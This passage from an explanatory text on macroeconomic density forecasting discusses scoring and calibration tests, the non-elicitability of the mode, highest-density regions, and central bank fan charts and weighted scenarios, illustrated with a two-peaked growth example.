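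Lerch and colleagues tested whether weighted scores make Diebold-Mariano tests more powerful and found little benefit. When one of the two forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares their likelihoods (the Neyman-Pearson lemma), which is close to what the unweighted log score does. Weighted scores can also be misleading in small samples. If the threshold is so extreme that no outcome has crossed it, the forecast with less probability in the tail gets the better score, even if the true tail is fat.

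### Calibration tests can miss the shape

The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome y is u = P(y), the forecast's cumulative probability at y. If one-step forecasts are correct, their PITs are uniform and independent over time. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the PITs' cumulative distribution and the uniform one. Berkowitz's test converts the PITs to normal values and checks for a mean of zero, a variance of one and no correlation between neighbouring quarters.

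Uniform PITs do not show that each quarter's density has the right shape. Suppose financial conditions reveal in advance whether growth will follow N(2, 1), as it does in 70 percent of quarters, or N(−4, 1). A forecaster who ignores financial conditions and reports the running example's two-peaked density every quarter has perfectly uniform PITs, even though each forecast has a peak that should not be there. The log score reveals the error, because a forecaster who used financial conditions would score 0.61 higher per quarter on average.

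The opposite mistake, leaving out a second peak, can also go unnoticed. Suppose a forecaster reports N(0, 1) every quarter. Conditions are tight in a tenth of quarters, and in those quarters growth always falls in the outer half of the forecast distribution, below −0.67 or above 0.67. In the remaining quarters, 56 percent of outcomes fall in the central half instead of 50 percent. Pooled over all quarters, the PITs are uniform, so they don't show that the density should have had two peaks under tight conditions. Plotting the PITs separately for tight quarters would show that none falls between 0.25 and 0.75.

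In *On SETAR Non-linearity and Forecasting*, Clements, Franses and Smith (1999) show how weak the pooled tests can be. They simulated data from threshold autoregressions, fitted a linear autoregression, and tested its one-step forecasts. The table shows how often tests at the 5 percent level rejected these forecasts after 200 quarters, for two designs with the same large jump in the intercept.

| Test of the linear model's forecasts | Same error variance in both regimes | Different error variances |
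|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test of the PITs | 4% | 15% |
| Berkowitz's joint test | 6% | 16% |
| Normality of the forecast errors | 6% | 77% |
| Whether the threshold model's point forecasts add information | 98% | 71% |

In the first design, the linear model puts the centre of the density in the wrong place in most quarters, but its errors roughly cancel over the sample, so the PITs look fine. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test's highest rejection rate in the study was the 15 percent in the second design. The normality test looks powerful in that design, but it also rejected the forecasts of the threshold model, which had the correct form, in 20 percent of samples.

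### Too few quarters with two peaks

The figure of 18 forecasts for the log score assumes that the true density has two peaks in every quarter. Adrian and colleagues found extra peaks one quarter ahead in only four episodes in 46 years. Suppose 6 percent of quarters have the two-peaked density of the running example, and one model forecasts it correctly while the other forecasts the matching normal. The average gain in log score over all quarters is then only 0.028.

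If the two models gave identical forecasts in all other quarters, a Diebold-Mariano test would need about 420 quarters, or 105 years, to detect the better model with 80 percent probability. In practice, two models differ a little every quarter, and if those differences average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the test needs nearly 1,300 quarters, or more than 300 years. Both calculations treat crisis quarters as independent, but crisis quarters cluster, so the test would need even more data.

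We should therefore expect an insignificant difference in average scores even if the extra peaks are real. For the same reason, if a model with occasional extra peaks scores significantly better over 25 years of data, the improvement probably comes from the centre or width of its forecast distributions in ordinary quarters.

### Selecting crises after the fact

Scoring forecasts only during crises rewards the wrong forecasts, though it may seem an obvious way to increase the test's power. The next table adds a third forecaster, who predicts a contraction every quarter. It shows expected scores over all quarters and over the 30 percent of quarters in which growth came from the lower component.

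| Forecast | CRPS, all | CRPS, contractions | Log score, all | Log score, contractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 1.59 | 2.95 | −2.03 | −2.62 |
| Normal, same mean and variance | 1.70 | 2.80 | −2.49 | −3.08 |
| N(−4, 1) every quarter | 3.97 | 0.56 | −14.02 | −1.42 |

The permanent pessimist wins easily on both scores if the evaluation covers only contractions. By CRPS, even the plain normal beats the true distribution in those quarters. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They show that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, because forecasters then do best by reporting a density proportional to the weight times the density they believe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that even sorting forecasts into groups by outcome biases the evaluation of each group.

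The effect appears in real forecasts of US growth from 1985 to mid-2011, for which Lerch and colleagues compared four models. One quarter ahead, an autoregression with changing coefficients and volatility had a better CRPS (0.292) than a plain autoregression (0.330). In the 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the plain model had a slightly better CRPS (0.654 against 0.659) and a much better log score. The more flexible model was ahead again on a threshold-weighted CRPS, which focused on the same low growth rates but was computed over all quarters.

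One can safely select quarters by what the forecaster knew beforehand. For example, one can score only the quarters in which the NFCI was above a fixed level when the forecast was made, or only those in which the forecast had two peaks. Either rule keeps false alarms in the sample along with hits. The forecaster should set the rule before seeing the scores. The small number of such quarters remains a problem.

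### No scoring rule for the mode or the number of peaks

A forecaster might also want to score a forecast of the mode, the location of the main peak, directly. A scoring function elicits a statistic if it makes the statistic's true value the best point forecast. Squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median. Claudio Heinrich proved in 2014 that no scoring function elicits the mode if the true distribution can have any density. His proof uses densities with a tall, narrow peak that holds almost no probability, so a forecaster could observe thousands of outcomes without seeing one near the mode.

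*Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) shows that the mode has no valid score even for continuous densities with a single peak. Consider two densities that are almost flat between 0 and 10, one with a slight peak at 3 and the other with a slight peak at 7. Under a valid score, the forecast 3 must do better on average for the first density, and the forecast 7 for the second. As the peaks shrink, both densities approach the same flat one, so the two forecasts must have the same average score over that interval. The same is true of every interval that contains both points, and the proof uses this to show that the score cannot depend on the forecast. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) also rules out a natural workaround, computing the mode from a few other statistics that are identifiable from outcomes.

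The number of peaks is not elicitable, so no score can specifically reward a forecaster for getting it right. If two distributions share the value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of them must share it too. But N(2, 1) and N(−4, 1) each have one peak, while an equal mixture of them has two. Evidence for a second peak has to come from scores for the whole density or for particular events, such as growth falling between −2 and 0.

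A forecaster who needs a single most likely outcome can instead score an interval of fixed width, for example by counting how often growth lands within half a point of the forecast. This score favours the one-point interval with the highest probability. In the running example, that interval is centred at 2 and has probability 0.27, compared with 0.11 for the interval centred at −4.

### Linear and nonlinear models compared

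Economists began to compare densities from linear and nonlinear models in the late 1990s, when few published forecasts included a density. Clements and Smith (2000), in *Evaluating the forecast densities of linear and non-linear models*, studied US output growth and unemployment. According to the working-paper version, *Evaluating The Forecast of Densities of Linear and Non-Linear Models* (1998), they extended the PIT methods that Diebold, Gunther and Tay had just introduced. Their work shifted attention from point forecasts, which nonlinear models had rarely improved, to the rest of the distribution.

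Clements, Franses and Smith applied similar tests to US output. They fitted a linear model and a threshold model to data up to 1973 and forecast the quarters up to 1990. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejected neither model's densities. They then simulated new data from the estimated threshold model, which made the data nonlinear by construction. The test rejected the linear model's densities in only 3 percent of these samples, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. When a linear model's PITs pass this test, that is therefore very weak evidence that US growth is linear.

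*Bayesian nonparametric methods for macroeconomic forecasting* (Marcellino and Pfarrhofer, 2024) is the broadest recent comparison. It forecasts growth, inflation and unemployment with linear VARs, VARs with drifting coefficients, BART and Gaussian processes. Each model had a small version with four variables and a medium version with 14 for the euro area or 19 for the United States. The forecasts cover 1985 to 2022 for the United States and 2001 to 2021 for the euro area.

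Medium-sized linear VARs with stochastic volatility were hard to beat. The flexible models brought almost no improvement on average for GDP growth, but they did better for unemployment and inflation. Relative to a medium-sized linear VAR with constant variance, small versions of BART and the Gaussian process lowered the CRPS for unemployment one quarter ahead by about 7 percent in the euro area and up to 11 percent in the United States. Medium-sized BART lowered some inflation scores by up to 5 percent in the euro area and 14 percent in the United States.

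The gap between linear and nonlinear models usually narrowed as the number of variables grew. Marcellino and Pfarrhofer suggest that flexible functions partly make up for variables missing from a small model. A second peak in a small nonlinear model's forecast may therefore appear because the model omits a variable that would distinguish between the two outcomes.

Gains were larger in particular periods. In recessions, medium-sized Gaussian processes lowered the CRPS for GDP growth by about 5 percent, and the CRPS weighted towards the lower tail by almost 10 percent. For euro area unemployment in recessions, the CRPS fell by about 20 percent, and by almost 30 percent with more weight on high unemployment. After the pandemic began, BART and Gaussian processes improved the scores for US inflation by 20 to almost 40 percent. The text describes these results as one quarter ahead, but the benchmark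 scores in the tables match the one-year horizon. The results are therefore evidence about forecasts in which shocks have had time to pass through the nonlinear function, not about one-step densities. Splitting the sample by recessions also selects quarters partly by their outcomes, and there are only three euro area recessions and four US recessions in the periods covered.

None of these scores tests for extra peaks. Marcellino and Pfarrhofer say that their nonparametric densities may be skewed or have several modes, especially at longer horizons, but they report only the CRPS, its tail-weighted versions and the absolute error of the median. They find that a model's relative CRPS very often matches its relative absolute error, which suggests that most of the gains and losses come from the centre of the forecast.

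Studies from 2025 are somewhat more favourable to nonlinear models. Lima and colleagues report that their version of BART also beat Bayesian linear VARs, including for features of the density beyond its mean. *A Flexible Approach to Augmenting a Bayesian VAR with Nonlinear Factors* compares a linear VAR, a Gaussian process VAR and a linear VAR with added tree-based factors. At horizons beyond one quarter, the tree-based version was significantly more accurate than the linear VAR in most comparisons, whether it had one factor or eight, while the Gaussian process VAR was only slightly better than the linear one. The largest and most consistent gains were for the federal funds rate, where the CRPS fell by more than 30 percent in 2008–2019. Interest rates were near zero for much of that period, and a linear model cannot represent a floor. Nonlinearity clearly improves the forecast in this case,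 but a floor more naturally produces a skewed density than one with two peaks.

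## Reporting a skewed or multi-peaked forecast

Most published forecasts give one central number and an interval around it. For a normal density, a reader can reconstruct the whole density from these. In the running example, 0.7 N(2, 1) + 0.3 N(−4, 1), they leave out the main point, that growth will probably be near 2 or near −4 and is unlikely to fall in between.

### Intervals and highest-density regions

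A central 80 percent interval leaves 10 percent of the probability on each side. In the example, it runs from −4.4 to 3.1. Nearly half of that range, from about −3.1 to 0.4, contains only a tenth of the probability.

In *Highest-density forecast regions for nonlinear and non-normal time series models*, Rob Hyndman proposed summarizing such cases instead with a highest-density region, the smallest set of values with a stated probability. Scrucca, in *Highest Density Region (HDR) Levels*, formally defines the region as every value y with f(y) ≥ c, where f is the density and c is the largest cut-off that still gives the region the required probability. In the example, the cut-off for 80 percent is 0.083, and the region consists of two intervals, −4.9 to −3.1 and 0.4 to 3.6, neither of which contains the mean of 0.2. Their combined length is 4.8 points, compared with 7.5 for the central interval.

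If the density has a formula, a forecaster can find the highest density region by numerical integration. For simulated forecasts, Hyndman's (1996) density quantile algorithm is easier.

1. Estimate the density, either by averaging the bell curves from the posterior draws or by kernel smoothing.
2. Evaluate the estimated density at each simulated value.
3. Sort these heights. For an 80 percent region, the cut-off is the height that a fifth of them fall below.
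4. Find where the density crosses the cut-off. The crossings are the ends of the intervals.

Hyndman's *hdr* documents an R function that follows this method. The function returns the ends of each interval, the mode and the cut-off, and it can list all local modes. It uses kernel smoothing by default, so the bandwidth can affect the number of intervals.

A forecaster should state the probability of each interval separately. In the example, the lower interval has a probability of 0.18 and the upper one 0.62, which a reader could not guess from their lengths. Showing regions at more than one probability level also helps. The 50 percent region is a single interval, 0.9 to 3.1, and the lower peak appears only in regions with a probability above 56 percent. Hyndman's *Visualization of probabilistic forecasts* (R-bloggers, 2014) shows 50 and 95 percent regions for a threshold model of blowfly numbers.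 The forecasts have two peaks after the first ten steps, and the 50 percent region splits in two.

A central interval is still better for some purposes. Its limits are quantiles, so a reader knows that growth has a 10 percent chance of falling below the lower limit of an 80 percent interval. Growth-at-risk is also defined as a quantile because it is meant to give this kind of information. Quantiles convert directly when a forecaster changes units, for example from log GDP to GDP, whereas a highest-density region must be recomputed.

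The central interval can also give better warning of a contraction when the contraction is less likely. Suppose the weight on N(−4, 1) is 0.14 instead of 0.3. The 80 percent highest-density region is then a single interval from 0.2 to 3.8, which excludes the contraction, while the central interval still extends down to −3.4. Quantiles are the best way to report how bad outcomes could be, even though highest-density regions best show where outcomes are likely.

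### Which single number to give

Many users want one number, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of error is for them. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) notes that econometricians define a point forecast as the number that minimises expected loss. People often expect this number to show both what is most likely and what matters for a decision, the paper adds, but no number does both in the running example.

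| Point forecast | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Chance that growth lands within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 0.2 | 8.6 | 2.54 | 6% |
| Median, 1.4 | 10.1 | 2.28 | 23% |
| Mode, 2.0 | 11.8 | 2.36 | 27% |

The mean suits a user whose losses grow with the square of the error, such as a finance ministry for which one large miss is worse than several small ones. The median suits a user whose losses are proportional to the size of the error. The mode suits a user who wants the most likely value, but it can jump after a small change in the weights. If the weight on the contraction rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the mode moves from 2 to −4, while the mean falls by only 0.12.

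If overestimating growth does more harm per point than underestimating it, the best single forecast is a quantile below the median. When overestimates do twice as much harm, it is the one-third quantile, which is 0.3 in the example. When they do four times as much, it is the 20 percent quantile, −3.6. A modest change in the relative harm therefore moves the best forecast across the gap between the peaks. A forecaster who doesn't know how harmful each kind of error is to users should publish the density or several quantiles.

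### The most probable path and the most probable value

The mode causes a further problem when forecasting more than one step ahead. A common shortcut is to take the most likely value for next quarter, treat it as data, and forecast the quarter after that. *Parametric Modal SARIMA Models with Skewed Distributions* (Galarza, Mercado Londoño and Lachos, 2026) studies this procedure in SARIMA models, which are linear time-series models with a seasonal pattern. The paper models the mode of each observation rather than its mean, using skewed shocks with a mode of zero.

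They proved that iterating one-step modes gives the most probable path, the peak of the joint density of all future values. One step ahead, the path's value is also the most probable value. At longer horizons it generally isn't, because a later value depends on a weighted sum of several shocks, and the mode of a sum of skewed variables usually differs from the sum of their modes.

The table shows results from their simulations with 1,000 observations and strongly skewed shocks, only 14 percent of which fall below the mode. Each entry is the true density at the forecast divided by the maximum of that density, so 1 means the forecast is at the peak. The corrected forecast uses the mode of the whole weighted sum.

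| Steps ahead | Iterated modes | Corrected mode | Mean from a Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.998 | 0.940 |
| 6 | 0.103 | 0.998 | 0.953 |
| 12 | 0.089 | 0.998 | 0.952 |

From the second step on, even the ordinary mean is closer to the most probable value than the iterated modes are. The sum of several shocks is more symmetric than a single shock, so its mean and mode are closer together. With symmetric shocks, the model needs no correction.

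All the densities in these simulations have one peak. When a density has several peaks, the shortcut can end in the wrong regime. Suppose the economy is expanding, with growth distributed N(2, 1). Each quarter it has a 30 percent chance of entering a contraction, which lasts at least through the following quarter and has growth distributed N(−4, 1). The most probable path is growth of 2 in both quarters, because the economy keeps expanding with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But a contraction in the second quarter has probability 0.51, so the most probable value for that quarter is −4.

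To find the most probable value at each horizon, forecasters can simulate many full paths and take the mode of the simulated values at that horizon. Galarza and colleagues recommend that forecasters state whether they are reporting the most probable path or the most probable value.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England introduced fan charts in 1996 to show the uncertainty around its inflation forecast. A fan chart shades bands of decreasing probability around a central path. The Bank based its charts on the two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one normal to the right half of another at their common mode, rescaling the halves so that their heights match there. If the two normals have standard deviations s₁ below the mode and s₂ above it, the probability of an outcome below the mode is s₁/(s₁ + s₂), and the mean differs from the mode by about 0.8(s₂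 − s₁).

This lets a committee express a judgment about the balance of risks by changing one number. At a press conference in November 2022, Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden described the "historically large skew on the inflation fan chart" as the Bank's way of quantifying the upside risk to inflation, according to Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*

The two-piece normal always has one peak, so it can represent a remote bad scenario only as a long tail. With a mode of 2, s₁ = 3.95 and s₂ = 1.70, it has the same mode, mean and variance as the running example. But it gives a 28 percent chance of growth between −3 and 0, when the true chance is 6 percent. If a committee divided between two outlooks used this distribution, its published chart would give considerable probability to outcomes that neither side expects.

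In their December 2025 slides, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues report that the inflation fans were relatively well calibrated but the growth fans less so. Quantile regressions did better in some respects, especially in the tails. Aikman and colleagues also criticise the fan charts for not separating past forecast errors from judgment, which makes it difficult to tell why a fan has a particular shape.

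### From fan charts to scenarios

Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024. The Bank's published aims for the review included helping its Monetary Policy Committee identify and quantify risks, and communicating those risks better. According to Adrian and colleagues, Bernanke advised the Bank to rely more on scenarios because fan charts are difficult to interpret and convey little of the reasoning behind the risks. A scenario describes what would happen to the economy under stated assumptions.

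The Bank began publishing explicit scenarios in November 2025, according to the same history. Fan charts remain in its public data files, but their width and shape now come only from past forecast errors. In response to another of Bernanke's recommendations, the Bank also analyses its past errors, most recently in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

In April 2026, when war in the Middle East made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios. In the scenario with the lowest inflation, the rate peaked at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of 2026 (Reuters, 2026).

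The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) returned to using a central projection, in which inflation rises to around 5 percent by the middle of 2027. The report adds two scenarios. In the first, energy prices rise sharply again and feed through strongly to wages and other prices. In the second, demand is too weak for that to happen. The report's overview explains how policy might respond in each case, but gives no probability for either.

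More central banks have begun using scenario analysis. Adrian and colleagues cite a survey of 25 central banks in which the share doing so rose from about 25 percent before the pandemic to about 45 percent in 2025. In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios and no central forecast, and declined to give the scenarios' relative probabilities because US trade policy was so uncertain.

Scenarios suit a forecast with two peaks better than a two-piece normal does, because they can describe separate outcomes and the reasons for them. But scenarios without probabilities serve Bernanke's aim of communicating risks better than the aim of quantifying them. Readers can't tell whether an adverse scenario has a 3 percent or a 30 percent chance, and nobody can score the forecast afterwards.

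### Combining scenarios into a distribution

Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, a Federal Reserve working paper, propose a way to attach weights to scenarios. They start from a baseline density, several scenario densities and a reference density from a separate source, such as a quantile regression. They then choose the weights α that bring the mixture

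f(y) = Σ αⱼ pⱼ(y)

as close as possible to the reference density p(y).

To measure closeness, imagine that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to draw a value from f or from p, and that you have to judge which one it came from. The expected probability that you give to the wrong source is

∫ f(y) p(y) / (f(y) + p(y)) dy.

This equals 0.5 if the two densities are identical and less if they differ. If even the best weights leave it well below 0.5, the scenarios probably miss some risk that the reference contains. The 2025 paper also adds an artificial "backstop" scenario with a wide spread. A large weight on the backstop suggests that the named scenarios are incomplete.

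Central banks often publish only a central number for each scenario, so the forecaster has to supply the rest of the density. The paper uses entropic tilting, which finds the density closest to the baseline that has the required mean or quantiles. Treating the central number as a mean or as a median can produce very different densities. Suppose the baseline is N(1.3, 1.1²) and the scenario's central number is −0.4. If that number is a mean, tilting shifts the whole bell curve down so that it is centered at −0.4. If it is a median, and nothing else is required, tilting multiplies the baseline by about 8.2 below −0.4 and by about 0.53 above it. The scenario density then has a sharp peak at −0.4 and a second one at 1.3, a shape that comes from the method rather than from any economic risk.

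In their 2026 paper, Adrian and colleagues avoid this by shifting the whole baseline density to each scenario's central number. They applied the method to the forecasts that Federal Reserve Board staff prepared in December 2007, the month the recession began. They used two reference densities, which they fitted to forecasts from the New York Fed's staff and from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The probability of negative growth over 2008 was 25 percent in the first and 7 percent in the second.

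| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, survey reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4 | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| More room to grow | 1.9 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| Greater cost pressure | 1.2 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Market-based interest rate | 1.6 | 0.027 | 0.031 |

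The weight on the credit crunch depends almost entirely on the reference density. With the New York Fed's density as the reference, the closeness measure was 0.430. The shortfall was mainly in the lower tail, because even the credit crunch was milder than the risks that the New York staff saw. The Board's staff could have made this useful diagnosis at the time.

The exact weights are less reliable because the method caps each scenario's weight at the baseline's, and several weights in the table are at that cap. The cap also affects the test for missing scenarios. "More room to grow" alone matches the survey's density better (0.469) than the optimal mixture does (0.452), so part of the mixture's shortfall comes from the cap rather than from missing scenarios.

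Adrian and colleagues warn that the weights are generally not probabilities. They are probabilities only if all the densities come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping. A regime-switching model with known parameters meets both conditions, so the 0.7 and 0.3 in the running example are probabilities. The 2007 scenarios overlap, because a housing correction and a credit crunch can happen together, so their weights are not probabilities.

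The mixture also takes on the shape of the method's reference density. Both papers forecast growth in their 2007 and 2018 applications, and the 2026 paper uses skewed t densities as references. These have one peak, so a mixture with two clear peaks would match them poorly even if it were correct. For December 2018, the financial-recession scenario had growth of −0.7, compared with 2.4 in the baseline, and received a weight of 0.07 with the New York Fed's reference. The two centres are about 2.4 standard deviations apart, so a weight that small lengthens the lower tail without creating a second peak.

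### A full density or a few scenarios

When a forecast has two well-separated peaks, summarizing it as a few scenarios with probabilities loses very little information. "A 70 percent chance of growth around 2 and a 30 percent chance of growth around −4, give or take 1 in each case" describes the whole density of the running example. The spread within each scenario is essential because without it a reader would not know that growth has a 5 percent chance of falling below −5.

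The New York Fed's staff worked in roughly this way before the financial crisis. They gave each scenario a weight based on judgment and combined the scenarios into one distribution. Their warning for 2008 drew heavily on their knowledge of credit markets, which is evidence that scenario weights can include information missing from a survey. However, one episode is not enough to show that such weights are usually accurate.

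A full density is better than scenarios when the forecast is skewed with a single peak. Splitting such a forecast into "normal" and "bad" scenarios requires an arbitrary boundary and suggests a gap between outcomes that isn't in the model. A density also gives the probability of any event a user cares about, while scenarios are better for explaining how growth, inflation and interest rates would move together. An institution can publish both, as long as the scenario probabilities agree with the density.

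### What to publish with the forecast

Readers cannot judge from a two-peaked chart alone how much to rely on it. Six further pieces of information would help.

1. The conditioning values, and how unusual they are. The forecaster should give the percentile of each important starting value and the number of comparable past quarters. For an assumed value, the forecaster should also give its distance from the model's own prediction in error standard deviations, which is what made the most extreme financial stress scenario so unreliable.

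2. The probabilities of a few events, chosen in advance, such as negative growth or growth below −3. These numbers do not depend on how the reader interprets a curve, and anyone can score them later.

3. The weight of each peak and its uncertainty. The weight is the probability on that peak's side of the trough. A peak's height is a poor guide to it, as the low but wide collapse peaks in the bubble forecasts showed. The forecaster should report how much the weight varies between simulation runs, which shows numerical error, and between posterior draws, which shows how well the data determine it.

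4. The share of the variance that comes from parameter uncertainty, kept separate from uncertainty about the current regime. A policymaker who can wait for next month's figures needs to know which one dominates, because those figures may reveal the regime but will barely improve the parameter estimates.

5. The past episodes behind each peak, found by leaving out one crisis at a time. Readers can then decide whether the present resembles those episodes, which may involve facts that are not in the model, such as changes in bank regulation.

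6. The result from a linear benchmark with the same data, conditioning values and treatment of volatility. If both models give similar event probabilities, a user can act on them without settling the dispute about shape. If they differ, the gap shows how much the decision depends on the nonlinear model. In the running example, a normal forecast with the same mean and variance puts the chance of growth below −3 at 14 percent instead of 25 percent.
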